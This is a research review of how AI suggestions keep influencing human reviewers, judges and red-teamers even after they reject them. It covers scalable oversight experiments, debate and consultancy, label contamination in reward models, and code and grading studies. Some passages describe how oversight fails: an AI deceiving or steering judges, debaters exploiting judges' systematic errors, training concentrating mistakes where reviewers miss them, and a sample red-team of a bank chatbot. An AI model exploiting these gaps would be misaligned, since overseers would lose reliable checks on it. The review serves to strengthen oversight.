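Collins also claims that people more often adjust too much than too little. In his reanalysis of an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who could change ten of a statistical model's forecasts made them less accurate. He also cites Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 studies, in which people working with an AI usually did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022) similarly note in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, which concerns human advisers, that people would usually make better estimates if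 they gave advice more weight.

A team can do badly even when it gives the AI enough weight, though. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate two sources of loss by imagining an ideal decision-maker who accepts the AI's answer as often as the participants did, but always on the best occasions. The gap between her score and the best possible one is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little. The gap between her score and the participants' is the loss from accepting its answers on the wrong occasions. On law school admission questions from an earlier experiment, participants relied on the AI slightly too much, but this lowered their scores very little. Most of their loss came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong occasions.

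People can trust an AI too little on average and still keep their answers too close to its suggestions when they have caught an error. Collins's evidence is mostly about the average, and it can't establish how much a suggestion still influences people after they rightly reject it.

Even when a reviewer's shift is reasonable, it can cause trouble for whoever uses her score. If a funder averages her 6 with the AI's 9, the AI's opinion counts twice, once directly and once through her. A funder who wants an independent check has reason to keep even reasonable shifts out of her score.

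### Tests in which the right amount of influence is known

The continued influence effect may also be partly reasonable, because a retraction can be wrong. If a reviewer thinks the vendor's notice about random scores has a one-in-ten chance of being mistaken, she has reason to keep about a tenth of her original shift in judgment.

Desai, Madsen and Pilditch (2020), in *The rational continued influence of misinformation*, worked out how much people should still believe a retracted claim in typical news reports. In one report, a police officer blames a crash on a drunk driver, and the claim is later withdrawn. They asked 101 people how reliable each source was and how likely it was to make a false statement. By Bayes' rule, those answers implied that belief in the claim should stay above its starting level after the retraction, while trust in the sources should fall. But very few of them carried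 out the full calculation, so their reliance on the claim may have been reasonable partly by luck.

The size and even the direction of the error depended on how the researchers measured belief. In an earlier account of this work, *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation* (Madsen, Desai and Pilditch, 2019), people who read a retracted claim agreed more with statements based on it than people who had never read it. But when asked directly how likely the claim was, the first group gave figures below the starting level, which is too low by the model's standard. The researchers had to infer that starting level from a control group's answers, so the overcorrection is less certain than the continued influence.

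Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis (2025), in *Retractions*, removed the doubt about sources. They placed a "truth ball", either yellow or blue, in a box with two yellow and two blue "noise balls". Participants saw the color of each ball drawn, but not whether it was the truth ball, and estimated the chance that the truth ball was yellow. Three of the five balls are yellow if the truth ball is yellow, and two if it is blue, so one yellow draw should raise a person's estimate from 50% to 60%.

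Later in a round, participants sometimes learned whether a randomly chosen earlier draw had been the truth ball or noise. A noise ball carries no information, so participants who learned that a draw was noise should have returned to the belief they would have held without it. On average, they stopped 3.2 percentage points short. A new draw typically moved beliefs by 7.4 points, so a little under half of a typical draw's effect remained.

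This is good evidence that some residual influence is a mistake. Participants had no reason to distrust the correction and no stake in either color. Forgetting doesn't explain the result either, because the earlier draws were on the screen. Gonçalves and colleagues think retractions are harder to process, because a person has to recall what she learned from the draw before she can work out what its retraction means. Participants did take longer over retractions and made larger errors. They did better when the retracted draw was the most recent one, perhaps because they could go back to their previous answer.

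The experimenters chose at random which draw to check, and this mattered. If they had announced only noise balls, each announcement would have made the other draws more likely to be genuine, and participants should have changed their beliefs accordingly. Similarly, when an auditor reports only an AI's errors, readers may reasonably take each report as a sign that the AI's other answers passed.

However, participants did not decide for themselves that a ball was noise, so their error may differ in size from that of an overseer who has found the flaw in an AI's argument.

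### People who reject a suggestion differ from those who accept it

Comparing people who rejected a suggestion with a control group that never saw it gives a biased measure of residual influence, because people choose whether to reject, and those who do usually had different opinions to begin with.

Suppose that, without help, half of 100 reviewers would give an application a 4 and half would give it a 6. The AI gives it a 9. The reviewers inclined towards a 6 accept the AI's score, and those inclined towards a 4 reject it. If the rejecters ignore the 9 completely, they average 4. A similar control group that doesn't see the AI's score averages 5, so the AI appears to have pushed the rejecters a point away from its score. If the 9 instead pulls every rejecter up by a point, they average 5, the same as the control group, and the AI seems to have had no influence on them.

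Randomly assigning people to see the suggestion does not solve this, because they then decide for themselves whether to reject it. Clark and Lewandowsky's deepfake experiments, for example, compared viewers who believed the confession was fake with an entire control group. The comparison understates the video's influence on these viewers if people who already thought the official was honest were more likely to believe the warning.

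Recording a first estimate only partly helps, because two reviewers may both start at 5 while one is much surer. The surer reviewer is more likely to reject the AI's suggestion of 9 and would also have moved less towards any advice. Reviewers who reject the suggestion would then seem well protected from its influence partly because they were surer from the start.

### An experiment that would separate bias from updating

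A better experiment would randomize as much as possible. Reviewers would score a long series of applications, with chance deciding whether they see an AI score for each one. Some AI scores would come from a real system and the rest would be random digits. Reviewers would know the proportion of each, how accurate the system is, and how often flaws appear in its right answers and in its wrong ones. Whenever they saw an AI score, they would record whether they rejected it and how likely they thought it was to be right.

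Then, as in the experiment with colored balls, some of the AI scores are chosen at random for checking. Reviewers are told truthfully whether each of these was real or random, and then give their final scores. A separate group scores the same applications without seeing the AI's scores.

The size of the mistake is the difference between the final scores reviewers give after learning that a digit was random and the separate group's scores for the same applications. The comparison has to include both reviewers who had accepted the digit and those who had rejected it. Chance then decides who is in each group, and nobody has a reason to use a random digit, so any difference is an error.

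Among reviewers who rejected a random digit, the researchers can also compare those who learned it was random with those who did not. Reviewers are randomly assigned to these two groups only after they reject the digit, so the groups should otherwise be alike. The difference between the groups shows how much of the digit's influence disappears once people know it is worthless. Some of that influence may have been reasonable, and the researchers can calculate how much from the AI's known record.

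To measure the total influence on rejecters, the researchers also need to know how those reviewers would have scored an application without the AI. They could have another group submit final scores before seeing the AI's score, then ask those reviewers whether they reject it. The researchers could then compare rejecters who saw the score early with rejecters who saw it late. This works only if seeing the score late doesn't change who rejects it. A reviewer who has just committed to a 5 may be quicker to dismiss an AI score of 9, so the researchers should at least check that both groups reject equally often.

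### Moving too far away from a suggestion

People can also overcorrect. *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) reports five studies comparing people who formed their own judgment before receiving advice with people who received the advice first. The advice was typical of what others had guessed. Those who saw it first gave fewer answers close to it, were more likely to judge it unfavorably, and looked for more cues beyond it.

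*Some Advice on Advice*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes one of these studies, in which 605 people guessed the age of a person in a photograph. The advice was the median guess of a separate group, but participants were told only that it came from another survey taker. People who saw the advice before guessing tended to guess somewhat higher or lower than it. In a study with 1,232 people, some advice was extreme, such as an age of 20 or 60 for a man of 40. When people saw this advice first, their guesses moved towards it and became less accurate. Seeing advice first therefore led people to overcorrect when the advice was good and to anchor on it when it was bad.

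This makes averages misleading. Suppose people who never see advice mostly guess between 38 and 42. Others see 40 first, and then half guess 36 and half guess 44. Both groups average 40, so the advice appears to have had no effect, although it has pushed almost everyone away from a good answer. Attraction and overcorrection can also cancel out when some reviewers correct too little and others correct too much. In both cases, researchers need to compare the full spread of answers.

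Truncating negative weights of advice to 0 causes the opposite problem. If a group of grant reviewers all start at 5 and see the AI's score of 9, and half then move to 6 and half to 4, their average weight is 0. Truncation raises it to 0.125, so the group appears to have moved towards the AI.

Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt truncated weights this way in the six experiments in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (2015). Participants estimated such things as the distance between two capitals, then saw advice that differed from their own estimate by 5% to 150%. On average, they moved further towards advice that was further away, even when it was very far from their estimate. That counts against the idea that people are safe from a suggestion because it seems extreme, but the truncation would have hidden anyone who moved away from the advice.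 Such cases are probably rare when people make their own estimate first, as the paper notes that negative weights and weights above 1 usually make up less than 5% of cases.

When the advice was closest to their own estimate, participants in some of the experiments left that estimate unchanged about 80% of the time but became more confident in it. A reviewer who rejects an AI's score of 6 and keeps her own 5 may likewise feel that the AI has confirmed her judgment, which is reasonable if the AI reached its score independently. In these experiments, the extra confidence was unfounded because the researchers had calculated the advice from each participant's own estimate. Participants didn't know this, so their reasoning wasn't at fault.

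## What happens when people judge the AI's own answers?

In scalable oversight, people judge answers that they often couldn't have produced themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who can't tell from reading it whether it will run. Researchers hope to turn such judgments into easier ones that people can make reliably, for instance by giving the judge an AI assistant.

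Someone judging whether an AI's answer is correct is unusually exposed to suggestions she may later reject, because she has to read the answer, usually before she has formed a view of her own. The grant reviewer could have closed the AI's assessment and read the application on its own. The AI assistant helping the judge is often the same model that wrote the answer, or a similar one, so it may repeat or defend the answer's mistakes.

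Even a judge who hasn't seen the answer may be able to guess it. Recchia and colleagues imagine a person who has to determine whether a powerful model truthfully claims to be aligned, meaning that it has the goals its developers intended. She knows what the model will say and that it is usually right about other things, and her employer may hope the claim is true.

### Questioning an AI about its answer

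Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments on how people judge an AI's answers. In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They estimated how likely each option was to be right, questioned a chatbot about it, and then gave their estimates again. They knew the chatbot was usually but not always right. The researchers had recorded its direct answer to every question beforehand, and exactly three of the four answers were right for each participant.

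Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by copying the AI's recorded answers. They fell short of that because they missed roughly 100 of the 576 questions where the recorded answer was right, more than the 72 they got right out of the 192 where it was wrong.

Participants also moved towards the AI's answer when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues measured this in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. After participants questioned the chatbot, their log-odds for its answer rose by an average of 1.51 when it was right and 0.80 when it was wrong. Someone who started at 50% would end at 82% for a right answer and 69% for a wrong one. The smaller rise for wrong answers shows that participants could tell good answers from bad ones to some extent.

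The figure of 0.80 probably understates how strongly a wrong answer sways people, because the chatbot did not always defend the answer it had recorded beforehand. In 20 of the 72 cases where participants were not misled by a wrong recorded answer, the chatbot had argued for the right one during the conversation. In 40 others, participants noticed it contradicting itself or worked out the answer by asking about the problem in different ways. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work against a model that is consistently wrong or that deceives people competently.

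Half of the participants had to read two arguments written by the AI, one for each option, before their conversation. They moved less towards the AI's answer than the others did (1.07 versus 1.60 on the log-odds scale), and they were more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong. This fits older research in which people became less biased after considering the opposite view. But the researchers hadn't planned that accuracy comparison, and the arguments didn't clearly improve accuracy overall. Final accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, and the two groups' improvement over their first answers did not differ reliably.

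The arguments also made people's probability estimates less accurate. The average Brier score, which measures the gap between stated probabilities and actual outcomes (lower is better), was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without them. This is probably because the AI was right three times out of four. People who trusted it fully were confidently right more often than confidently wrong, while people who had read both sides hedged. An AI that was wrong more often could easily reverse the result.

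### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

The second experiment gave people a much better chance to catch the AI's mistakes. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban over several weeks. For each question, they recorded their view, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, recorded their view again, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI tools. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions. Half of the participants also received six points to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

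Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when that answer was wrong. This happened in both groups and among the later recruits, who earned a $15 bonus for most of the questions they answered correctly. Participants' notes suggest this was because many looked for something that contradicted the AI, found nothing and took this as support. One who had accepted a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

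That inference is reasonable up to a point. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time, and a search exposes 30% of its wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Of every 100 answers, 75 are right and 17.5 are wrong but not exposed, so someone who finds no error should become about 81% confident in the answer. If the search does expose an error, her confidence should fall to zero. Her average confidence across all the wrong answers should therefore be about 57%, below the 75% she started with.

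In the experiment, average confidence in the wrong answers rose instead. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports existing beliefs. Someone who searches for the terms in the AI's explanation will mostly find pages showing that the terms exist and mean roughly what the AI said, which can look like confirmation even when the conclusion is wrong. The set had only 12 wrong answers, though, so a few questions with unusually misleading search results could account for some of the rise.

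The list of points to check didn't help. People who had it got 73% of the questions right, compared with 74% for those who did not. They moved towards wrong answers just as much as the others and towards right answers slightly less. Part of the problem was the quality of the lists. Experts who reviewed the lists for the 12 wrong answers thought only 39% of the points were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer. A reviewer who works through a list like this may feel she has been thorough, even though the AI has in effect chosen what she checks.

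Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer and were also right 73% of the time, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Nearly everyone who saw the AI's answers scored close to 75%, which is what a person would get by always agreeing with it. The group of ten was far too small to show that the AI made the best researchers less accurate, and its members were not randomly chosen. But the pattern is what one would expect if people deferred to the AI on most questions.

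These experiments measure deference to the AI, not influence after rejection. A participant who raises her estimate for a wrong answer from 50% to 69% has been at least partly persuaded by it. The experiments do show that a judge can question an AI at length, or research its answer for 20 minutes, without ever rejecting the answer. They used models from 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and binary questions outside most participants' expertise. Recchia and colleagues note that the bias may be weaker when the judges are experts or have a better procedure to follow.

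### A strategy that works until the AI knows more

An earlier experiment had more encouraging results. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who could talk to a fallible language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Participants said they had cross-examined the model and asked it for specific facts, which suggested that ordinary people could supervise a more knowledgeable system just by questioning it well.

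Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the transcripts and doubt that this explains the result. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on factual questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examination helped, one might expect longer conversations to lead to right answers more often. The researchers suggest that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer.

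That strategy can beat both the person and the model without anyone catching a mistake. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses on the rest. Alone, she gets 40% + 60% × 0.25, or 55%. The model gets 70% right, both on the questions she knows and on the others. If she uses her own answer when she has one and the model's when she doesn't, she gets 40% + 60% × 0.7, or 82%. The gain over the model comes entirely from questions she knows and the model gets wrong. Once the model correctly answers every question she knows, deferring to it on all of them works just as well.

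The transcripts don't prove that people followed this strategy, because people would also talk longer about questions they found hard, and get more of those wrong, however skillfully they questioned the model. Recchia and colleagues found no link between a conversation's length and its success on a reading task where participants had too little time to read the whole story and so rarely knew the answer. Bowman and colleagues' result still stands, but it is weak evidence that people can tell when a model's argument is wrong.

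### Claims that a judge hears and then sees refuted

Researchers have proposed several formal procedures for judging AI answers, and in each a judge can encounter a false claim and later reject it. The simplest is consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. In many experiments, the researchers assign the adviser the correct answer half the time. In open consultancy, which Recchia and colleagues used in their experiments, the adviser chooses which answer to argue for.

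In a consultancy, nobody is assigned to refute the adviser, so the judge has to discover false claims herself. By the time she discovers one, she may have used it to interpret much else the adviser said. Suppose the adviser says that a contract is void because one party signed under threat, and the judge reads the rest of the case with that in mind. When she learns several messages later that the threat came after the signing, she can drop the claim, but she may still regard the other party as a bully. According to Recchia and colleagues, earlier experiments found that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, which made the judges less accurate when the adviser's side was assigned at random.

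In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, so the judge will always hear a case for a wrong answer, but she also hears from an opponent with an incentive to attack it. Research on the continued influence effect suggests the opponent may help, because people rely less on a discredited explanation when they are given another to replace it, as the opponent does here. But a debate that runs for several turns also repeats the false claim, even if only to refute it, and corrections work less well on claims that people have seen several times. A judge who already knows which side the model favors may also see the refutation as the weaker case.

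Human judges have done better with debate than with an adviser assigned to argue a random side. Such an adviser is fairly easy to beat, since judges who trust it are right only half the time. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using any of these procedures did better than with a frontier model that simply argued for its own preferred answer.

A critique, which is an AI-written list of possible flaws in an answer, can instead lead a judge to score the answer too low. Suppose an assistant lists five flaws in a good report, and the judge establishes that three don't exist. If those three still sway her, she will score the report lower than if she had seen only the two real ones. Researchers could test this by adding false criticisms to randomly chosen lists, letting judges refute them, and comparing their scores with those of judges who saw only the real criticisms.

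Most research on these procedures would miss such an effect. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, point out that studies usually check whether the judge's verdict is correct, and much less often whether she found the real problem. Their collection of expert-checked errors includes arguments that rightly call a computer program faulty but blame the wrong part of it. A judge who accepts one of these arguments is scored as correct, although she is wrong about where the fault lies. The same kind of material would let researchers test whether a judge who correctly rejects an answer still relies on one of its false claims.

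### Showing the evidence without the verdict

An assistant could also leave out its conclusion and show the judge only what it found. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, compared this with other kinds of help. Participants checked whether single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models were accurate, and could search the web. An AI fact-checker had already searched for sources, picked out quotations, written its reasoning and reached a verdict. The researchers split online workers into ten groups of about 72 and showed each group a different selection of this material, or none of it. The main comparison covers 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had little confidence and was right only about 60% of the time.

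People without help were right on 67.3% of these sentences, and people who saw only the search results and quotations were right on 73.3%. No other kind of help produced a clear improvement. The reason becomes visible when the sentences are separated by whether the AI's verdict was right:

| What participants saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
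| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | clearly worse than without help |

The complete output helped most when the AI was right, but it cut the odds of a correct answer roughly in half when the AI was wrong. The sources and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the sources may still have been useful when the AI was wrong, because an AI can draw the wrong conclusion from a good source.

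The AI's verdict clearly did harm when it appeared with a confidence score or with the AI's reasoning. The experiment doesn't show that the verdict alone is harmful. People who saw only the verdict did somewhat worse than unaided people when it was wrong, but the difference could have been chance. Their overall accuracy wasn't reliably different from that of people who saw the quotations. These results fit the idea that a conclusion alone influences people less than the reasons they are given to believe it.

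Another group saw two complete outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one arguing that it was not, much like a single-turn debate. They were about as accurate as unaided people, whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong. They may have ignored the material, which was twice as long as anything the other groups had to read.

Showing evidence alone also did not help reliably. When Jain and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a bonus for accuracy, people with the quotations scored 72.4% and people without help scored 68.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. In a later round, after many workers had practiced the task, unaided accuracy across all the sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and the complete output with its confidence score now made people less accurate overall. A procedure that helps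 beginners could therefore make experienced reviewers less accurate.

More recent experiments bear on the question less directly. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the model had little confidence. When the model's preferred answer was right, people who saw the answers were 17.4 percentage points more accurate than people who didn't. When it was wrong, they were 5.3 points more accurate, a difference that could be chance, so the suggestions did no visible harm but didn't help people catch errors much. People also tended to settle on the first answer and dismiss the second, even when the second was correct.

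In another condition, Xu and colleagues had the model divide each question into smaller ones and ask people for help with those it was unsure of. Accuracy depended less on whether the model was right, which the researchers attribute to participants not seeing its answers. But they also describe the screen as showing the model's answer to each smaller question. The result is therefore poor evidence that hiding an AI's answers helps, although dividing up a question may have other advantages.

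An evidence-only display can work only if people read the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or call for more research. Two source passages were one click away, and they rated these the most useful information they had, whether the AI was right or wrong. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which summarizes the experiment, 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, the sources were links to outside websites, and people clicked at least one only 22% to 28% of the time.

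Everyone in the experiment saw the AI's verdict, so the results don't show what people would have decided from the passages alone. A hint comes from a small trial run in which Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true, with no time limit, and noticed that they often read the passages and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added a time limit so that people would engage with the AI's output. An organization that wants independent judgments might prefer the original setup.

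Leaving out the verdict doesn't completely remove the AI's influence, because the AI still selects which sources to show. If it picks three quotations that support a claim and misses the one that refutes it, a reviewer may reach the AI's conclusion without being told what it is. With no verdict to reject, she would also have no particular reason to be on her guard.

### What happens to training data

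Developers use people's judgments to train AI systems as well as to check them, so an influence too small to matter in any one review can matter when it affects thousands of scores in the same way. Suppose people score answers from 1 to 10 with the help of an AI assistant, and that a rejected suggestion keeps a weight of 0.1. That weight is invented, since nobody has measured it for this kind of work. The score that goes into the training data, called the label, is then

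label = unaided score + 0.1 × (AI's score − unaided score)

If a person would have given an answer a 5 on her own, but the AI's score of 9 moves her a tenth of the way toward it, the label is 5 + 0.1 × 4, or 5.4. Companies often have several people score the same answer and average the results, which largely cancels out the differences between strict and lenient scorers. But if all of them saw the same 9 and moved a tenth of the way toward it, their average will settle at 5.4 instead of 5, however many of them there are.

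The table shows how little extra raters help. If individual scores typically vary by one point around the average, the combined random and shared error is √(0.4² + 1/n), where 0.4 is the shared error and n is the number of raters.

| Raters | Random error | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.41 |

The shared error hardly matters with one rater, but with 100 it is almost the only error left, and the close agreement among the raters makes the average look more trustworthy than it is. Error here means distance from what people would have said without the AI. If the AI had noticed something real that the raters missed, 5.4 could be closer to the truth than 5, but it would not be an independent human judgment.

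Many developers train a reward model on such labels. This separate model learns to predict the scores people would give, and the developers then use its predictions to train the main system. None of these experiments tested what a reward model would learn from contaminated labels, so the rest of this paragraph is an inference from the arithmetic. If the assistant scored every answer too high by the same amount, little would change, because the answers would keep their order. Random errors would mostly average out over many answers, but predictable ones would remain. For instance, if the assistant always overrated answers with a confident tone, the reward model would learn to score confident answers slightly higher, even if every rater had noticed the problem and rejected the assistant's score.

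Even a small shift toward the assistant's scores can change which answer wins. Suppose raters on their own would give a plain answer 6.0 and a confident one 5.8, while the assistant gives them 6 and 9. If each label moves a tenth of the way from the raters' score to the assistant's, the plain answer stays at 6.0 and the confident one rises to 5.8 + 0.1 × 3.2, or 6.12. The reward model would then learn to score the confident answer higher, even though people liked it less.

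Training could then make the problem worse, because the main system learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that this kind of pressure concentrates an AI's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. It also warns that AI systems with shared training may produce more similar outputs than different people would. If the assistant and the system in training come from the same family of models, the assistant may overrate the answers that the system tends to give. A smaller group of people who had never seen the assistant's scores could reveal this, even though asking more people who had seen them would not.

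*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from AISI, notes that asking people more questions can overcome random mistakes but not systematic ones. It proposes a debate in which one AI defends a claim and its opponent may overwrite the human judge's answers to a small share of questions, say 1%. The defender can then win only with an argument that would still hold if the judge were wrong on any such set of questions.

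This protects against mistakes only if they are that rare. People may be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer the argument towards those questions. Residual influence would make the share of questions people get wrong even harder to estimate, because a judge might answer a question correctly when asked it on its own, but wrongly a few minutes after reading a false claim that she has already rejected.

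## How does the problem appear in red-teaming and AI-assisted review?

Red-teamers and reviewers usually have to find a problem before they can judge it, whereas a debate judge already knows which question to answer. A suggestion they reject can therefore affect where they look as well as what they decide. If an AI tool lists three faults in a contract and a lawyer establishes that none of them is real, she has still spent time on those three clauses that she could have spent checking the others.

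### How a dismissed failure could narrow a search

Suppose a red-teamer has ten hours to test a bank's chatbot. An AI tool suggests that people could get account details from the chatbot by pretending to work for the bank. She tries this, it fails, and she rejects the suggestion. But impersonation is now on her mind, so she tries posing as a police officer and then as a relative. She spends little time testing instructions hidden in an uploaded document, an attack nobody had suggested to her.

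A simple model with invented numbers shows what this could cost. Say the chatbot has one serious failure, equally likely to be in any of ten areas, and each hour in the right area gives her an even chance of finding it. After t hours there, the chance that she has found it is

1 − 0.5^t

If she spends an hour on each of the ten areas, her chance of finding the failure is 50%. The tool's proposals might instead lead her to spend three hours on each of two areas and half an hour on each of the other eight. Her chance would then be 87.5% if the failure is in one of the two and about 29% if it is anywhere else. Overall, her chance would be 41%, nine percentage points lower, even if she accepted none of the proposals.

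The same shift would make sense if the tool's proposals did indicate where serious failures were. If half of all serious failures were in the two areas it pointed to, concentrating on them would raise her chance from 50% to about 58%. She can't tell which situation she is in from her own search, because she would need to know how often the tool's proposals lead to real failures in the same area.

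Rejecting a suggestion could also lead the red-teamer to search an area too little. One failed impersonation is weak evidence that other kinds will fail, but she may stop trying impersonation altogether and miss a version that works.

Her sense of how serious a failure is could also change. Suppose the tool predicts that the chatbot will transfer money to strangers and rates this 10 out of 10 for severity, but the prediction turns out to be wrong. She then discovers that the chatbot reveals customers' home addresses. This may look minor compared with the imagined theft, so she might give it a 5 instead of a 7. Anchoring would have the opposite effect, pulling her rating up toward the 10. It is hard to guess which effect would be stronger.

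No published experiment seems to have tested any of this with human red-teamers. A suitable experiment would give some red-teamers each a list of false proposals from randomly chosen areas and let them check and dismiss every item. The researchers could then measure whether they kept searching the areas on their list for longer than people with no list, and whether they missed more of the real failures elsewhere.

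### Where reviewers look

Code review is the closest work that researchers have studied. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues had 29 experts review programs, sometimes starting from a review written by a language model. When experts had the AI's review, they tended to focus on the places it had flagged instead of searching the rest of the code. They found more minor problems than they did without it, but the number of serious problems they found did not increase, and they saved no time.

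This is good evidence that flags direct attention, but it mostly concerns flags that people accepted. The experts thought most of the AI's points were valid, so they had reason to look where it pointed. Nobody knows whether reviewers also keep looking near a flag after they have dismissed it. A mistaken flag might even take up more of their time, because it can take longer to establish that code is correct than to confirm an obvious bug. That close reading may still turn up a real bug nearby.

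An AI's explanation can draw attention away from the work under review. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes an eye-tracking study of people deciding whether to accept an AI's advice about a shift plan. When the advice came with an explanation, they looked more at the explanation and less at the plan. They did not accept significantly more of the advice, and their confidence did not change. People seem to have relied on the explanation instead of checking the plan, but a log of acceptances and overrides would show no effect.

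A good explanation can help a planner even when it leads her to look at less of the plan, because it can send her straight to the one shift that matters. But if two other shifts clash and she never looks at them, she will miss the clash even if she then rejects the advice.

### Correcting labels that an AI has filled in

Reviewers who check an AI's labels don't have to decide where to look, since each label comes with the material it describes. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. For example, workers saw 533 given as the AI's figure for a company's emissions of a certain type in 2020, and had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, which let them choose where to put the errors.

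Workers could err by leaving a wrong figure in place, which Beck and colleagues call undercorrection, or by marking a correct figure as wrong, which they call overcorrection. Each worker saw ten tables. The first three figures were all correct for half of the workers and all wrong for the other half. Only the remaining seven figures counted towards the results, and everyone saw the same seven, of which four were wrong and three correct.

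Workers who started with three wrong figures were about as accurate on later figures as workers who started with three right ones, and the two groups undercorrected and overcorrected at similar rates.

This null result gives no reason to think that an organization could put its reviewers on their guard by beginning each session with a few obvious mistakes. It also counts against the worry that a few good answers at the start lull reviewers into accepting whatever comes next. With so many participants, the experiment would probably have detected a large effect in either direction.

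It also helps to show when an AI's errors have a lasting influence. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, people kept making an AI's mistake after the researchers had switched the AI off, but that AI had made the same mistake every time. Beck and colleagues planted four kinds of error, including figures from the wrong year and numbers with two digits confused, so workers had no single wrong rule to learn. The experiments differ in many other ways, but a reviewer may well be more likely to absorb a consistent error than a few scattered ones.

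However, workers had to notice the early errors for themselves. Those who missed all three had no reason to become suspicious, and their results may have hidden a change among those who noticed errors. The task also had only ten tables, so it could easily have missed a drift like the one Glickman and Sharot found in people's judgments, which grew from one block of trials to the next.

The workers' general opinion of AI predicted their performance better. A week before the task, 1,230 of them had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with more favorable views left more wrong figures in place and were less accurate, although they also rejected fewer correct figures.

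Skepticism probably helped partly because most of the figures that counted were wrong. In an invented example, a skeptic catches 70% of wrong figures and rejects 35% of right ones, while a more trusting worker catches 60% and rejects 25%. With four wrong figures out of seven, the skeptic handles 68% of them all correctly and the trusting worker 66%. If only one figure in ten were wrong, the skeptic would handle about 66% correctly and the trusting worker about 74%. A company that chose skeptical reviewers to check an accurate AI could therefore get worse labels.

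Half of the workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong, and they marked fewer figures as wrong than the other half did. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no lower. Some may have accepted figures they thought were wrong to avoid typing a correction, and a log would record this as agreement. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no clear effect.

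People also have to recognize an error before they can reject it. Workers caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit but only 31% of those that violated a definition in the instructions.

Workers who marked a figure as wrong clearly disbelieved it, so this experiment recorded disbelief more directly than most. But Beck and colleagues scored only whether people judged each figure correctly, and they had no group that read the tables without the AI's figures. Researchers could test for residual influence by comparing the replacements that workers typed in with the figures that other people extract unaided. They may find little, because someone who rejects 533 will usually copy another number from the table and has no reason to enter one between the two.

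### A harsh grade from an AI

A teacher who rejects a suggested grade can settle on one between it and their own, so grading leaves more room for partial influence. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong score, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human colleague. According to Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, more than 1,300 teachers in Greece took part. The score was always 5 out of 10, and a checklist showed which parts of the student's answer were right. For some teachers the score was too harsh because the work deserved an 8, and for others it was too lenient because the work deserved a 2. Each teacher then gave a final grade.

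The researchers measured how far this grade was from the fair one:

fairness gap = |final grade − fair grade|

When the 5 was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger among teachers who thought it came from an AI. For example, if teachers correcting a colleague raised the grade to 7 on average, which leaves a gap of 1, teachers correcting the AI would have raised it to only about 6.8. When the 5 was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

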